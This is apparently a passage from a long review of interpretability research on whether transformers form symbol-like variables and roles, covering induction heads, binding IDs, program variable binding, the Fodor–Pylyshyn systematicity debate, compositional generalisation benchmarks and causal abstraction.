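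Despite the shared name, symbolic induction heads and ordinary induction heads are largely separate, since a head's score on one hardly predicted its score on the other (a correlation of 0.11). They also seem to work differently. An ordinary induction head attends to the item that followed an earlier copy of the current one. A symbolic induction head apparently retrieves the variable that held the same position in an earlier example, which is simpler than working out the next variable from the ones before it. In a version of the task with four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB, the queries and keys of the symbolic heads matched an item's position in its example better than they matched the preceding variable.

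Symbolic induction heads overlap much more with the heads already identified as the source of "function vectors", with a correlation of 0.86 between the two scores. A function vector summarises the task that the examples demonstrate, and adding it to the activations in another prompt can make the model perform that task. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used such vectors to study the same three stages in three model families. With no examples in the prompt, injecting a function vector raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent. The vector largely replaced the symbolic induction stage, but it only worked if the retrieval stage was intact. Wessel also detected the circuit well before the models became accurate, and the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Examples in the prompt thus seem to activate a mechanism that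 the model already has.

### Models and tasks

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models with between 124 million and 72 billion parameters. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were nearly perfect after ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, which fits the idea that the task depends on these heads.

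But GPT-2 did have heads that passed the causal tests for the second and third stages. If symbolic induction heads get their variables from abstraction heads, it isn't clear where GPT-2's got theirs. Either the variables can come from somewhere else, or the test for the second stage also detects heads that do something less abstract. Size alone is unlikely to explain GPT-2's failure, because *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (Al-Saeedi and Härmä, 2025) found that a two-layer model trained on sequences that follow abstract templates can learn such a template and use it to complete a sequence.

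Llama 3.1 70B also went through the three stages on two less artificial tasks, one with letter strings (such as "i j k" becoming "i j l") and one with synonyms and antonyms. However, it relied on partly different heads each time. For symbolic induction, heads' scores on synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63. The tasks share the order of the steps more than a single mechanism that can apply any rule. For the letter strings, the MLPs after the retrieval heads seem to advance the retrieved "k" to "l".

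### Labels that tie facts together

A retrieval head can only turn A into "ks" if the model has recorded that "ks" is currently A. Yang and colleagues did not test how the model records this. They assumed a mechanism that Feng and Steinhardt (2023) had found in models reading simple facts, described in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* One passage from that paper states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. To answer, the model has to keep track of which person goes with which country.

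Feng and Steinhardt propose that it gives each pair a label, which they call a binding ID, and adds the label to the vectors of both members:

vector at "Bob" = f(Bob) + b(2)
vector at "Thailand" = g(Thailand) + c(2)

Here b(2) and c(2) are the second pair's label in the forms used for people and countries, respectively. To answer the question, the model looks for the country with the same label as Bob. Adding vectors can work here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so each sum contains only one item and one label. Addition could not record who did what when a single vector had to hold a whole sentence.

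They tested this on LLaMA 30B. Replacing the activations at "France" with those of the first country in another passage made the model connect Alice with the new country, but did not change the country it connected with Bob. Changing the position codes so that the two countries appeared to have swapped places made little difference, so the model was not simply pairing each person with the nearest country.

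In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt changed only the labels. They estimated the difference between the first and second label by averaging over many passages, then added it to the model's representation of the first country and subtracted it from that of the second. Accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to 3 per cent or less, because the model now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping the people's labels had the same effect, and swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent. Using random vectors of the same length had no effect.

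Some of these labels work across tasks. With three pairs in the passage, where guessing gives 33 per cent accuracy, labels from the same task gave 88 per cent. Labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent, but labels from short biographies gave only 47. Feng and Steinhardt found that every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested used binding IDs, and that the interventions worked better in larger models. They also found a question-answering task in which the model bound the items directly, without a shared label.

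Unlike variable names in a program, which are either the same or different, binding IDs lie in a continuous space, and mixtures of them also work as labels. The model confuses pairs whose IDs are close together, though this hardly matters when there are only two or three pairs to separate.

### Retrieval from longer lists

Earlier work on short lists suggested that models retrieve an item by its group's place in the order, such as "the second clause". This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's result if the label records the order in which the pairs appeared, since their intervention on position codes would not change such a label. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 groups of items and compared this positional mechanism with two others.

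To separate them, they copied the last token's vector from one prompt into another, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The clauses in the receiving prompt pair Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, in that order, and the question is what Tim loves. The clauses in the source prompt pair Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

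| Mechanism | What the copied vector holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | tea |

Position was decisive only near the two ends of the list. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that position indicated only the approximate location there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and compensated for much of this imprecision.

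Which of the two mechanisms helped more depended on word order within a group. For "What does Tim love?", the answer, "tea", comes after the name, so the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, which the lexical mechanism can use to find the answer. For "Who loves tea?", the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea". Because attention runs only backwards, the vector at "Tim" cannot include information about tea, so the model has to form a pointer to "Tim" by other means and then follow it.

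The reflexive mechanism could have been an artefact, because a vector that already contained the answer "pie" would give the same result as a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a vector from a prompt whose answer was "cod" and copied it into a second prompt that did not contain that word. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later, after retrieval. The earlier vector must therefore have held a pointer, which had no target in the second prompt.

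They then fitted a formula to the scores of the 20 possible answers in Gemma 2 2B:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σₚ²) + w_lex[l] · 1(i = l) + w_ref[r] · 1(i = r)

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σₚ is greatest when p is in the middle of the list. The other two terms each add to the score of a single group. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's, where 1 means identical probabilities. Position alone, treated as exact, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. The same broad pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

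A program that looks up a variable gets the right value wherever the entry is stored, but these models retrieve facts by combining signals whose strength depends on the fact's place in the list. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The lexical mechanism also weakened. This may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

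### Variables in a program

In ordinary text, it is hard to say when a model learned to bind items together or what it did before. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on programs in which each line assigns a digit or an earlier variable to a letter. The last line asks for the value of one variable. A short version would be:

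b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:

The answer is 8, which takes three steps to find. The real programs had 17 lines, up to four steps, and other chains of assignments that the model had to ignore.

Accuracy stayed near 12 per cent for the first 800 training steps, while the model learned only that the answer was a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent. At this stage the model mostly gave the digit in the first or second line, which was often correct because long chains tended to begin there. After about 14,000 steps, the model began to learn a general method, and by the end of training its accuracy exceeded 99.9 per cent.

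Activation patching showed the value moving along the chain. In the example, information about the 8 passes to the "b" in the second line, then to the "q" in the third, and finally to the end of the prompt. A few heads in layers 6 to 9 carried out these steps, and one handled both the second and third, which suggests that the model uses similar representations for both. Digits and variable names also occupied separate groups of directions in the residual stream. Swapping only the digit directions changed the answer as predicted in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping the name directions did so in 87 per cent. In programs with four steps, however, patching could not trace the value past the second assignment, so the account of the longest chains is incomplete.

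The early shortcut also remained after training. When the answer was in the first line of a longer chain, the trained model sent the digit almost directly to the end of the prompt, without following the chain. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when necessary. The model can therefore reach 99.9 per cent accuracy without following the assignments in every program.

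### Training data and the emergence of the mechanism

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the ABA/ABB task to find out when they develop token-independent variables. Each prompt had one complete example and one incomplete one. Their main test computed the average activation at the example's third token under each rule, a for ABA and b for ABB. They then changed the activation h in an ABA prompt at every layer:

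h_new = h − a + b

They made the opposite change in ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the answer that fits the other rule. A network that has only learned facts about particular tokens should not flip its answer, because the averages contain little information about any one token.

| What varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
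| Number of different examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 tokens |
| Number of rules (vocabulary of 100) | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Tokens restricted to one role | Near 0% when all were | 98% when none were |

The first row is the least informative, because models with few training examples also failed on new prompts, so they had no general solution. In the last row, which is much more informative, each token appeared only as A or only as B in training. These models scored near the ceiling on new prompts of the same kind, yet hardly ever flipped. They had learned which tokens belonged to which role. With a vocabulary of 100, they failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles in the test. A model can therefore appear to have learned a rule on ordinary test prompts when it has no mechanism for one.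 With a vocabulary of 10,000, models passed the reversed test at every level of restriction, perhaps because so many separate associations are harder to learn than the rule.

The flip rate also depends on when in training one measures it. The figures for vocabulary and rules come from when accuracy first reached 95 per cent. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply when training continued far beyond that point. A much smaller network, with two layers instead of 12, took longer to learn the task with 50 tokens, but its flip rate was already 96 per cent when it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. More capacity can therefore delay the mechanism, even though binding IDs worked better in larger language models.

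Li and Webb's main network had the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2, in which Yang and colleagues had found almost no symbol abstraction heads. It developed three in its first layer, so the architecture does not prevent such heads from forming. But it did not develop symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and seems instead to have applied the rule by rotating the vector at the end of the prompt. In early layers, the two tokens of the incomplete example occupied separate directions for A and B. Later layers rotated these directions if the rule was ABA and left them unchanged if it was ABB, so that the correct token ended up in the directions that determine the output.

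The evidence for the rotation comes from probes that Li and Webb trained on prompts with one rule and tested on prompts with the other. In the first five layers, the probes tracked which token was A and which was B, and from layer 7 onwards they tracked which token was the answer. No intervention tested the rotation, so it is less well established than the abstraction heads. Li and Webb suspect, but have not tested, that the later heads need more varied rules or more uncertainty about which rule applies.

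They also removed features of the transformer that might favour symbolic processing. Giving each position its own MLP weights, or using the same matrix for queries, keys and values, left the flip rate at 100 per cent. Replacing the dot product between queries and keys with a small network reduced it to about 90 per cent. Even a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, reached 100 per cent in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps to learn the task. A second task, matching people with attributes, gave similar results. Flip rates fell from 100 to 44 per cent as training restricted more tokens to one role, and the perceptron again matched the transformer.

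Li and Webb conclude that diverse data matters more than architecture. Their evidence supports this well for tasks this small, but the inputs had a fixed length, so the perceptron could compare the same few positions every time. A language model has to find the relevant tokens wherever they occur. The flip rate is also a limited test of symbolic processing. With two rules, a single direction that records whether the third item repeats the first or the second could produce a 100 per cent flip rate. Li and Webb do not yet know how the perceptron uses that information to choose its answer.

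## Why symbol-like structure does not guarantee systematic generalisation

A network that binds words to roles, or tokens to variables, has some of the parts of a symbol system, but these parts do not guarantee that it will be systematic. A systematic network that can handle "dogs chase cats" can also handle "cats chase dogs". Some networks with symbol-like parts fail when a familiar problem changes slightly. Philosophers also disagree about whether even a system built from symbols would have to be systematic.

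### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against neural networks as models of thought has roughly six steps:

1. People's abilities to understand sentences come in clusters. No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".
2. Thoughts come in the same clusters, because understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses.
3. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain why minds with isolated abilities don't occur.
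4. The best explanation is that related thoughts consist of the same parts, put together in the same way.
5. A neural network, defined only as units joined by weighted connections, need not have representations with parts.
6. At the level of thought, then, the mind is not a neural network.

They could have argued from people's ability to understand endlessly many sentences, but a critic can deny that a finite mind has any unlimited ability. The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it needs only a few short sentences as examples.

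Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, interprets the link between thoughts such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" as a counterfactual: a person would not be able to think either one without being able to think the other. Suppose someone can have only four thoughts: John loves John, John loves Mary, Mary loves John and Mary loves Mary. If each thought has its own unstructured symbol, say ♥ for "John loves Mary" and ♣ for "Mary loves John", losing ♥ need not affect ♣. If the thoughts are instead built from symbols for John, Mary and loving, the person can lose "John loves Mary" only by losing one of these symbols or the rule that combines them, and would then lose "Mary loves John" too.

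The clusters of related thoughts that a person can have are limited. Someone without the concept of Mary can still think that John loves John, but not that John loves Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn also admitted that it is uncertain how systematic languages are. Aizawa suggests that the challenge is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is.

The argument also applies to how a network stores roles. If "John as subject" and "John as object" are separate features with nothing in common, a network could have either without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this objection to a proposal by Hinton. The experiments with withheld role-filler pairs suggest that many trained networks do not store roles this way.

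### Smolensky's reply and Aizawa's objection

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a neural network could behave systematically, but they asked what would explain that behaviour. They advised their opponents to treat networks as a way of implementing a symbol system, in which case a network would be as systematic as the symbols it implements. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) presents this as a dilemma. Either neural networks can't explain systematicity, and so are inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture, or they explain it by implementing a language of thought (a system of mental symbols with parts), and so are not an alternative to one.

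According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky accepted that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols and takes considerable ingenuity to get from a network, but he rejected the conclusion drawn from this. His answer was the tensor product representation, a sum of fillers multiplied by roles. The sum has something like constituents, so a network that can put both "John" and "Mary" in either role can represent a sentence and its counterpart with the names swapped. *Systematicity*, an early comparison with human subjects, partly supports him. In its simulations, two standard types of network generalised less than people did, while networks based on tensors overcame this limitation.

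Smolensky also held that networks only approximate symbol systems, coming closer to them in some limit. McCoy and colleagues call this view limitivism and favour it, partly because their edits to single roles and fillers in GPT-OSS sometimes failed. But errors in their fitted formula could have caused some of the failures, so the failure rate does not measure how far the model itself departs from a symbol system.

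A tensor product code can explain systematicity only if something ensures that the network uses one. Smolensky could design his networks to use such a code, but a transformer has to learn it. Matthews (1997), in *Can Connectionists Explain Systematicity*, concluded that Smolensky's explanation fails, and dismissed the symbolic explanation as little more than a promise of an explanation.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) recounts Aizawa's objection to the symbolic explanation. Aizawa describes a machine with symbols for John, Mary, Jane and several relations. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reverse sentences. The meanings of its sentences depend on their parts, yet the machine is not systematic. Recursion doesn't solve the problem.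 With a rule that puts "not" in front of any sentence, including one that already starts with "not", the machine still could not write "Mary loves John".

Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, argues that an arbitrary assumption does not explain systematicity even if it makes systematicity inevitable, and that symbolic and connectionist theories both rely on such assumptions. One example is the assumption that any name can go in any slot. Aizawa compares adding this assumption to a step in Ptolemy's astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system reproduces this fact only with a special assumption that ties their motion to the Sun's, and the rest of the system would work just as well without it. In Copernicus's system, the fact follows because both planets orbit inside the Earth's path.

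Goodale and Mascarenhas offer a partial answer. A grammar that allows a name in one slot but not in another needs an extra rule, so it is more complex than a grammar without gaps. Symbol systems are therefore systematic by default, but not necessarily. Aizawa reaches a similar conclusion in the closing chapter of his 2003 book, *Putting Matters in Perspective*. He calls the book a partial vindication of Fodor and Pylyshyn, because symbols explain some systematic relations that rival theories do not. For example, thoughts that depend on each other also concern the same people and the same relation. A theory that builds both thoughts from the same symbols explains this without any further assumption.

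For transformers, the dispute shifts attention from architecture to training, because the same architecture can produce networks with or without gaps. Eponon and colleagues go further and propose a new architecture with separate modules for reasoning, identity and memory. They compare techniques such as having a model write out its reasoning to Ptolemy's special assumptions. But a technique can work even if it is arbitrary as an explanation, so their argument is no reason to expect transformers to behave unsystematically.

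### SCAN, COGS and meta-learning

Behavioural tests measure how far a network's abilities come in clusters, whatever the explanation. In SCAN (2018), by Lake and Baroni, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The recurrent networks they tested did poorly on new combinations of familiar words. In COGS (2020), by Kim and Linzen, a network turns an English sentence into a representation of its meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

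Researchers train networks from scratch for these tests, so they know exactly which combinations are new. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) point out in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* that the tests are therefore a poor fit for large language models, which have probably already been trained on much of the material.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with an ordinary transformer and a new training method, meta-learning for compositionality. The network sees a few examples from an invented language and has to interpret a new phrase. Some words stand for coloured discs, and others transform the colours next to them. The main test languages had three transformations, which appear here with English names:

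| Word | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| thrice | Repeats the colour before it three times | "red thrice" gives red, red, red |
| surround | Puts the left colour on both sides of the right one | "red surround blue" gives red, blue, red |
| after | Swaps whatever stands on its two sides | "red after blue" gives blue, red |

The task uses nonsense words, such as "dax" and "fep", whose meanings change from one language to the next, so the network has to work them out from the examples. One colour word appears only by itself in the examples. The query then combines it with the transformations, which tests whether the network can use a familiar word in an unfamiliar position.

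The examples and the query form one long input, and the network's weights stay fixed during the test. Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore think the method is closer to pretraining than to the usual kind of meta-learning, in which a network keeps adjusting its weights on each new task. During the test, the network behaves much like a language model following examples in its prompt. Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4 on the same task, and it was right 58 per cent of the time.

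### Failures of the meta-learned network

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the most successful version of this network, which Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the examples from the original test, generated 100 random queries and tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

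One query they examined was "red surround blue after blue thrice", with blue as the held-out colour. The correct answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network often got this wrong, but it succeeded on "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which Lake and Baroni had used. The answer to Lake and Baroni's query is six blue discs, so a network could get it right without working out the correct order.

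Lake suggested shuffling the examples, in case their order was the problem. This raised accuracy on the query from 46 to 64 per cent. Some of the wrong answers fitted a possible but unintended grouping of the words. Counting those as correct would raise accuracy to 70 per cent before shuffling and 86 per cent after, but the remaining wrong answers fitted no possible grouping.

Accuracy also depended on which colour the examples had shown only by itself:

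| Held-out colour | Correct, original order (%) | Correct, shuffled order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62 | 73 |
| Blue | 56 | 60 |
| Red | 54 | 76 |
| Purple | 50 | 69 |
| Pink | 38 | 67 |
| Yellow | 16 | 41 |

A system that applied rules to variables would treat yellow like any other colour. The differences suggest that the network's method is still partly tied to particular words and colours.

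Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "thrice" with rules that repeat a colour some other number of times. During training, every transformation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or once, which only requires leaving the colour as it is. Between two and eight, its accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose, consistent with longer outputs being rarer in training. When the examples included a rule outside this range, the network also failed to copy an answer already in its input.

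Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. One network, whose training included rules with three and five discs but none with four, could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times. Output length could explain the failure at nine, but it is a less likely explanation here because the network had trained on longer outputs. Making all lengths equally common in training produced a network that struggled to generalise at all.

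Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that the network fails even as a demonstration of systematic behaviour, and that Lake and Baroni never explained why their training should guarantee it. The evidence for the behavioural claim is strong but comes from one small network and close variants of it. Lake and Baroni's human participants had solved a handful of the original queries without special training. Nobody tested people on the new queries, though Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail in the same ways as the network.

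### A symbol-like circuit with a fixed slot

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) worked out how a small transformer solves a similar task. The model's encoder and decoder have two layers each, with eight heads of each attention type per layer. After training on 10,000 problems, it solved 94 per cent of 2,000 new ones. The new problems could reuse individual colour assignments and rules from training, but not in the same overall combination.

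In one problem, A means red, B means blue, D means pink, and the only example of the rule S is that "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. The model has to interpret "A S B". It does so in three stages:

1. In the example, each colour in the output attends to its own symbol on the left and picks up that symbol's place. Pink comes from D, in third place, and blue from B, in first. The rule becomes "third, first, third".
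2. In the query, A is in first place and B in third. Attention heads pass these places on to the colours, so red is now marked "first" and blue "third".
3. The decoder goes through "third, first, third" and at each step outputs the colour with the matching mark. The answer is blue, red, blue.

This is very close to what a symbol system would do, with the places acting as variables and the colours as their values. Probes could not decode the rule in use from the model's activations, so the model seems to derive the pattern afresh from the example rather than store a separate representation of each rule.

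To test the account, Tang and colleagues swapped the place information of A and B. As predicted, the head that selects the output then attended to the other colour, while random changes to the places did not have this effect. But accuracy fell only from 94 to 76 per cent, because other heads do the same job in parallel. A second model, with three layers in each half and rules that took up to five symbols, developed a similar circuit.

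Yet writing "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduced accuracy to chance. The rule's symbol had always come second in training, and the circuit works only when it is there. The model separates roles from fillers and can handle new pairings, but each role is tied to a fixed position. Finding variables inside a network is therefore weak evidence of how general its abilities are, unless we also know how the network identifies those variables and what values they can take.

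### Cases and combinations missing from training

Some networks learn a structural rule even when a simpler one would fit their training data. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2025), Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as turning statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, and a structural rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "The dog that can bark will run", the word-order rule gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" and the structural rule gives "Will the dog that can bark run?" On new sentences, models trained to predict every word were consistently more likely to use the structural rule, while models trained with several other objectives often were not. Pruning showed that a single model could contain parts that followed the structural rule and parts that followed the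 word-order rule.

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested whether a transformer can fill in a missing case when the most similar examples have a different answer. The task was a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update together at each step. A cell became 1 if it and its two neighbours contained an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The pattern 011 gives 0, but the three patterns that differ from it in one cell (111, 001 and 010) all give 1, so any method that copies the answer of the most similar examples will get 011 wrong.

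Gray gave the model no feedback on cells determined by one of the eight patterns. A two-layer transformer still learned the missing case in 47 of 60 runs, but in only 8 of 80 with shorter training. The model got the information indirectly, because it predicted four steps in a row from its own earlier predictions, and a wrong guess about a hidden cell led to errors in visible cells at the next step. One step contains no information about the missing case, but two steps are enough to determine it. The experiment shows that transformers can do more than copy from similar examples, but not that they will extend a rule to cases their training leaves open.

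A second experiment by Gray comes closer to that. A model received numbers linked by two unknown operations in a row, such as AND followed by a shift of the binary digits, and had to write out the operations, the intermediate result and the answer. Seven operations gave 49 ordered pairs, and Gray left out one pair at a time. The model averaged 41.8 per cent accuracy on the missing pair, against 4.3 per cent for the best method based on similarity. Its accuracy varied widely between pairs, reaching 78.6 per cent on the easiest. If the model had learned each operation as a fully reusable part, a missing pair should have been about as easy as the 48 in its training data. In the four pairs Gray studied in detail, accuracy fell substantially when the model did not learn to write out the intermediate steps.

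Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, show that a new combination of operations may not require a new ability. Their models applied sequences of functions to strings of six letters. Suppose one function keeps only the vowels and another returns the most common letter. Applying them to "banana" in either order gives "a". The two orders agree on every string whose most common letter is a vowel, so a model that has learned one order can often get the other right without combining anything.

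Pruthi and colleagues therefore grouped sequences that gave the same result on at least 1 per cent of inputs and kept each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Models that had learned only from final answers then scored close to zero on new sequences. Their scores rose as more test sequences had an equivalent in training, which casts doubt on earlier reports of compositional generalisation in such models. Both these models and models that had learned to write out intermediate results did worse as the positions and neighbours of a function differed more between training and test. Li and Webb likewise found that varied training data mattered.

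Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that SCAN and COGS are too easy in another respect, because the input states which operations to perform. In their task, TranSGrid, a model receives two six-by-six boards of digits and has to find moves that turn one into the other. The moves shift rows and columns or rotate small blocks, and a later move can undo part of an earlier one. They trained seven transformers on 30 million examples and compared their performance on an ordinary set of new problems and a set built around moves that interact. The table gives the percentage of problems that three of the models solved.

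| Parameters | Ordinary test | TranSGrid | Hardest third of TranSGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25.8 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| 11 million | 71.3 | 32.1 | 5.4 |
| 88 million | 79.6 | 55.3 | 15.8 |

The hardest problems had reference solutions of 9 to 12 moves, while those in training had at most 9. But TranSGrid was also harder at lengths included in training. When Qi and colleagues limited the interactions between moves, or supplied all but the last move, scores returned to about the level of the ordinary test.

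Increasing model size from 11 to 88 million parameters raised the score by 8 points on the ordinary test and by 23 on TranSGrid. The results show that an ordinary test can miss a weakness. But even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the results don't establish that the weakness would persist in much larger ones.

### Compositional representations without generalisation

McCoy and colleagues found compositional codes in networks of a kind that often generalises poorly. To explain how such codes can coexist with poor generalisation, they use the example of word2vec, an early method that learns one vector for every word. Its vectors seemed to support analogies, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came close to "queen". Later work questioned this result, but their argument depends only on such vectors being possible.

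Suppose that king = (3, 1), man = (1, 1) and woman = (1, 2). The analogy then predicts (3, 2) for "queen", and a model trained on text with all four words might learn that vector. But word2vec is a lookup table with an independent entry for each word. If "queen" never occurs in the training text, its entry stays at its random starting value, which might be (−2, 0.5). The model doesn't use the pattern in the other vectors to set the entry for "queen". An analyst who studied only words from the training text would still find a perfectly compositional code.

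Unlike a lookup table, a transformer computes the vector for "hedgehog" as an object with the same matrices it uses for every other object, so it could get the vector right even if it never saw "hedgehog" as an object in training. But nothing guarantees this, and McCoy and colleagues leave open whether their explanation applies to transformers. The circuit that Tang and colleagues found suggests another possible explanation for failures to generalise. Its code for roles and fillers was sound, but the steps that assigned the roles depended on the position of one symbol.

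Dhar and colleagues looked for a gap between representation and behaviour in 12 language models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. One task was to decide which conclusions follow from a phrase with an adjective, for example that a red car is a red vehicle but a small elephant is not a small animal. Another was to recognise that a trenchcoat is a coat and a turncoat is not. Linear probes could recover relevant information from the models' activations at most layers, with similar results across versions of a model. The models' answers were much less consistent, and larger or instruction-tuned versions often did worse. On one task, instruction tuning lowered the smaller Llama 2 model's score from 78 to 18.

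This fits the idea that a model can represent how meanings combine without using that representation. But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on labelled examples of the task, while the models answered from a prompt. On the task with the red car, five of the models scored exactly 33.33. A model that always gave the same answer would get that score on a balanced set, so these models may not have attempted the inference. Dhar and colleagues also made no interventions, so it is unclear whether the information they decoded affects the models' answers.

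### Riddles, proofs and current models

Even larger and newer models can still respond to a question's familiar form instead of its content. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 well-known riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve.

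The models solved 84.9 per cent of the real riddles but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. Human participants solved 50.5 per cent of the real riddles and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones. Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. The size of the effect varied, and Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to most of the altered riddles.

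The models answered without extended reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure what they can do when they have time to check an answer. It also doesn't directly test systematicity, because the altered riddles don't combine parts in unfamiliar ways. But it does show one way a capable model can still behave unsystematically. If the model has memorised an answer to one question in a family, that answer can displace whatever general method the model would otherwise apply.

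Failures like these, and those of small transformers trained on coloured discs, don't limit what the strongest current systems can do. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in complexity theory open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. Writing such a proof requires combining known definitions and results in new ways over many steps, each of which must be valid, and this is incompatible with the view that neural networks can only repeat or blend combinations from their training data.

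But a single proof does not show systematicity, which concerns a whole family of abilities. A system that makes many attempts and checks them can be reliable even if the network's individual answers have gaps. Writing out the steps may also let the network solve a problem it could not solve in one pass, as the intermediate results did in Gray's experiment. A more direct test would give one model many variants of the same problem, with roles exchanged and symbols renamed, and count the variants it gets wrong. If it got none wrong, the model would be systematic in that domain, but Fodor and Pylyshyn would still ask why training on text produces systematic models.

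## Whether the structure belongs to the network or to the description

Researchers found all the symbol-like structure described so far by examining finished networks. Nothing in a transformer's design mentions subjects or roles, so the structure is post-hoc. It is also incomplete, because no description of it predicts everything the network does. Neither fact shows that the structure is imaginary. A description made afterwards can be accurate, and every useful description leaves something out. Four questions help to tell when there is a real problem:

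1. Who chose the description's vocabulary? McCoy and colleagues wrote the roles for GPT-OSS by hand.
2. Do rival descriptions fit as well? On the grammatical tasks, roles based only on word order did nearly as well as the task-specific ones.
3. How much behaviour does it leave unexplained? Edits to single roles and fillers in GPT-OSS failed about one time in ten.
4. How far does it hold beyond the test sentences? The circuit that Tang and colleagues described stopped working when the rule's symbol moved to the front.

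A post-hoc description is suspect if the analyst supplied its terms and other terms would have fit equally well. An incomplete description is suspect if its predictions are often wrong or if it fails on slightly different sentences.

### When a network implements an algorithm

The strictest common standard for a correct description is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define when a network L implements an algorithm H. There has to be a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a translation ω from changes in the network to changes in the algorithm, such that

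τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every change i that ω covers. Run gives the state that results. Changing the network and translating the outcome must therefore give the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

Their example is a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. A small network for the task, simplified from theirs, computes

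a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)
b = max(0, x₃ − x₄) + max(0, x₄ − x₃)
y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

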